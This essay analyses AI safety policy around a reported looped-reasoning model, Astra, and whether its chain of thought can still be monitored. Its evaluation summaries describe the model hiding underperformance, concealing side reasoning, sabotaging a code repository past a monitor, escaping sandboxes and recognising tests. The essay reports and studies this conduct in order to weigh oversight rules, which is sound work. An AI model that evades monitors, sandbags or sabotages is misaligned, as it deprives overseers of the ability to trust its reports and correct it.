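In the decoy test, telling Astra about the monitor made it write much less, even when nobody asked it to hide anything. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no chain of thought. When Astra wasn't warned, the monitor caught every attack. Sol was far worse at hiding underperformance on the knowledge questions, and the monitor that read its reasoning caught nearly every case.

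Tasks that need long reasoning gave a better result. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while working on software. The problems took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved them, but the combined monitor always detected this. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning of the kind that normally requires text. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* objects that text can help with a bad plan without revealing it, just as a conspirator can safely write down train times in a notebook that the police will read. The monitor had also been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier.

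The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could solve competition problems without writing anything. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. It also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's and more often unclear, though generally still understandable. It concluded that Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring, but it had not tested whether Astra does so.

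OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater intelligence. Korbak reports that control over the chain of thought rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Korbak also reports that, across generations, this control correlates closely with how well models do without written reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) adds that models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which makes it harder to separate the text developers grade from the text they leave alone.

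*Astra Is Hard To Monitor* argues that Astra's general ability probably doesn't fully explain its unwritten-reasoning result. The paper estimates that a model of that ability would score five to nine minutes, less than Astra's actual result. The excess could come from looping, contaminated test problems or some other change in training. OpenAI could test the role of looping by training two smaller models that differ only in their loops, but it has published no such comparison for Astra.

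OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that the new model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Its monitorability matters more than its predecessor's did because it is OpenAI's first released model to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Pachocki made his claim about depth in September, before this release, so it doesn't show how deep GPT-6.2 Astra is.

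### A modest increase or a broken norm

The reassuring interpretation is that Astra does somewhat more computation before each token and still writes out most of its long reasoning. Scott Alexander's point that a looped layer is no worse for oversight than an extra ordinary layer supports this interpretation, as does the hidden mathematics test. A researcher who posts as xuan said early on that people were overreacting, but that this would change if Astra ran something like 100 forward passes before each token. If Pachocki's figure is correct, Astra does not run that many for a single token.

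The alarming reading is consistent with all of this and concerns what comes next. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines". Kahn found several experts who worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about OpenAI normalizing the technique, which would lead other companies to copy and extend it. Once a company crosses a line as simple as "no recurrence", each further increase in recurrence looks small compared with the last. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, made a related point, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), that OpenAI would now be able to increase the recurrence massively.

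The norm that Astra broke is hard to find in writing. Korbak and colleagues set no such limit in their 2025 position paper, which Pachocki co-signed. The Frontier Model Forum prefers architectures that need written reasoning, but that doesn't rule Astra out either, because a model with twice GPT-4's depth still needs written reasoning for long sequences of steps. The norm was also less intact than Adler's word suggests, because IQuest had already published a looped coding model, though not a frontier one.

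A more serious weakness is that the norm depended on outsiders finding out. If the report is accurate, OpenAI took the step privately and the public learned of it from one unnamed person. A company that added the same depth with ordinary layers would have caused no outcry, although its model might have become just as hard to monitor. The reaction still did some good, because it got a chief scientist to publish a depth claim within hours. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* argues that alarm at an apparent breach is about the best coordination available until people have better information.

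The first-step argument is therefore a reason to quickly replace the unwritten norm with an explicit limit. It gives much less support to the claim that Astra's own loops make it dangerous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he thought the risk of sliding towards a large number of loops was very bad.

### Five verdicts

None of these rules was in force in September, so the verdicts are hypothetical.

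| Rule | Verdict on the public facts | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on recurrence | Probably breached | Whether any layer processes the same token more than once |
| Ban on unbounded depth | Probably met | How the loops store internal states, and the highest number of loops |
| Cap at twice GPT-4's depth | Met, if Pachocki is right | Both models' depth, by one stated method |
| Outcome-based limit | Unsettled, but a fail if hidden underperformance counts | A pass mark and an agreed strength of push |
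| Disclosure duty | Not fully met in public | What outside evaluators have seen in confidence |

**A ban on recurrence** would have required OpenAI to train Astra without loops. Many OpenAI employees must know whether Astra has loops, so an inspector could check compliance in a few interviews. The ban's benefit is less clear. Alexander's illustrative guesses are 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. With those numbers, OpenAI could have complied by building 180 separate layers. Astra would have needed more memory but done as much unwritten computation per token. If OpenAI is right about the cause of the decline, an Astra without loops would also have been almost as hard to monitor.

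**A ban on unbounded depth** would have allowed a small, fixed number of loops. Pachocki's statement suggests that Astra complies, but he did not say whether he was counting over one token or a whole answer. This matters if Astra uses the memory-saving form of looping described earlier, in which depth grows with every token. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI chose this form, and doing so would fit poorly with its insistence that Astra is not a neuralese model. To confirm this, an inspector would still have to see how the model stores its states.

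**A cap at twice GPT-4's depth** would have required OpenAI to calculate Astra's depth before training and keep it within the limit. Pachocki's claim that the depth is "within a factor of two" of GPT-4's implies that Astra would comply, but does not establish whether it would meet a cap of one and a half times GPT-4's depth. Compliance would also be weak evidence of how much Astra can do without writing. On the institute's test of unwritten mathematics, Astra scored 30.9 and Sol 3.6, a ratio of about 8.6. Even if contamination accounts for half of Astra's score, the rest is more than four times Sol's. A depth cap would not have detected that increase unless greater depth caused it.

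**An outcome-based limit** of the kind Evan Hubinger proposes would have required OpenAI to show, before using Astra internally, that a monitor could catch it attempting serious sabotage. OpenAI could have added this test to the alignment evaluations it introduced, which can block a model from internal use. Astra's results were mixed. The combined monitor caught the decoy attacks and the sandbox escapes, but in another test, Astra sabotaged a code repository with a small change that the monitor didn't rate as suspicious enough to flag.

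Astra fails if deliberate underperformance counts as sabotage, because OpenAI writes that it probably couldn't catch such underperformance reliably. There are good reasons to count it, since a model that underperforms unnoticed could mislead the evaluations that other safety decisions depend on. A drafter could also reasonably treat it separately, because it does much less immediate damage than disabling a monitor. Outside evidence can't settle the question yet, because the institute did not manage to complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

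OpenAI asked Astra to make itself easier or harder to monitor on a set of impossible coding tasks. Astra made its cheating somewhat less visible but could not make it more visible. This is mildly encouraging for this kind of limit, because a model could pass a monitorability test dishonestly either by making its cheating more visible during the test, which Astra could not do here, or by just not cheating during the test.

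**A disclosure duty** like Redwood's would have required a depth figure and its method, evidence about monitorability, and a policy stating which results would be unacceptable. OpenAI did well on the evidence, publishing results that made its own model look bad. It disclosed depth after a leak, as a ratio to the depth of a secret model. Under its policy, OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It has not publicly defined that limit, so when GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evasion in some tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether the limit was close, passed or irrelevant.

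Some outsiders may know more than the public. Zvi mentioned in *AI #195* on 19 November that OpenAI had introduced "somewhat embedded evaluators". If they can inspect the architecture, they could establish most of the facts missing from the table without publishing the design.

### Reference models, repeated doublings and what outsiders could check

GPT-4 was a convenient reference for OpenAI. It came out in March 2023, and people remember it as a model that had to write things down to reason well. If depth has grown by 22% a year, Redwood's estimate for ordinary models, then three and a half years of growth gives:

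1.22^3.5 ≈ 2.0

A frontier transformer with no loops would therefore probably have about twice GPT-4's depth by September 2026. That makes Pachocki's claim more reassuring about Astra, because a model within that range isn't unusually deep for its date. A permanent cap at twice GPT-4's depth would also already be close to restricting ordinary designs, which its supporters probably don't intend.

Comparing Astra with Sol would have been more useful for explaining the fall in monitorability. Suppose Astra has 1.9 times GPT-4's depth. If Sol has 1.8 times GPT-4's depth, then depth increased by only about 6% from Sol to Astra and is an unlikely cause. If Sol has the same depth as GPT-4, then depth increased by 90% and is a plausible cause. Pachocki's statement is true in both cases. A drafter should therefore ask for two comparisons, one with a fixed public model to limit the total increase in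 depth and one with the developer's previous model to reveal sudden changes.

Comparing each model only with the previous one would be a mistake, because the increases compound. If each model may have twice the depth of the last, Alexander's 120 layers could grow to 480 after two generations and 122,880 after ten, with every developer staying within the limit. Generations can also be short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other, so a limit that restarted with each release could have allowed a fourfold increase over Sol by November.

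An allowance tied to the calendar avoids this. If a cap of 240 layers rose by 22% a year, it would reach about 357 after two years, however many models a company released. The rule would also have to cover models still in training. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that on 28 August it restarted a large reinforcement learning run it had held back, as part of its work on future versions of Astra. This was four days before the public heard about Astra's reported design.

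Outsiders had very few ways to check any of this. They couldn't inspect the architecture, and they couldn't repeat the institute's mathematics test because OpenAI does not offer the public the setting that turns Astra's reasoning off. They normally see summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing in the institute's long simulated cyberattacks.

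Secrecy also made it harder for OpenAI to correct the rumours. Micah Carroll, who works on safety there, called it "incredibly stupid" to have a race to the bottom because people wrongly believed that OpenAI was using neuralese. Dean Ball, who had also joined the company, compared the dispute to arguing about a firm's finances on social media instead of relying on audited accounts. He called for legislation to establish independent technical assessments. If Pachocki had compared Astra with an open-weight model instead of GPT-4, outsiders could have recalculated the open-weight model's result, and an inspector would have needed to verify only Astra's.
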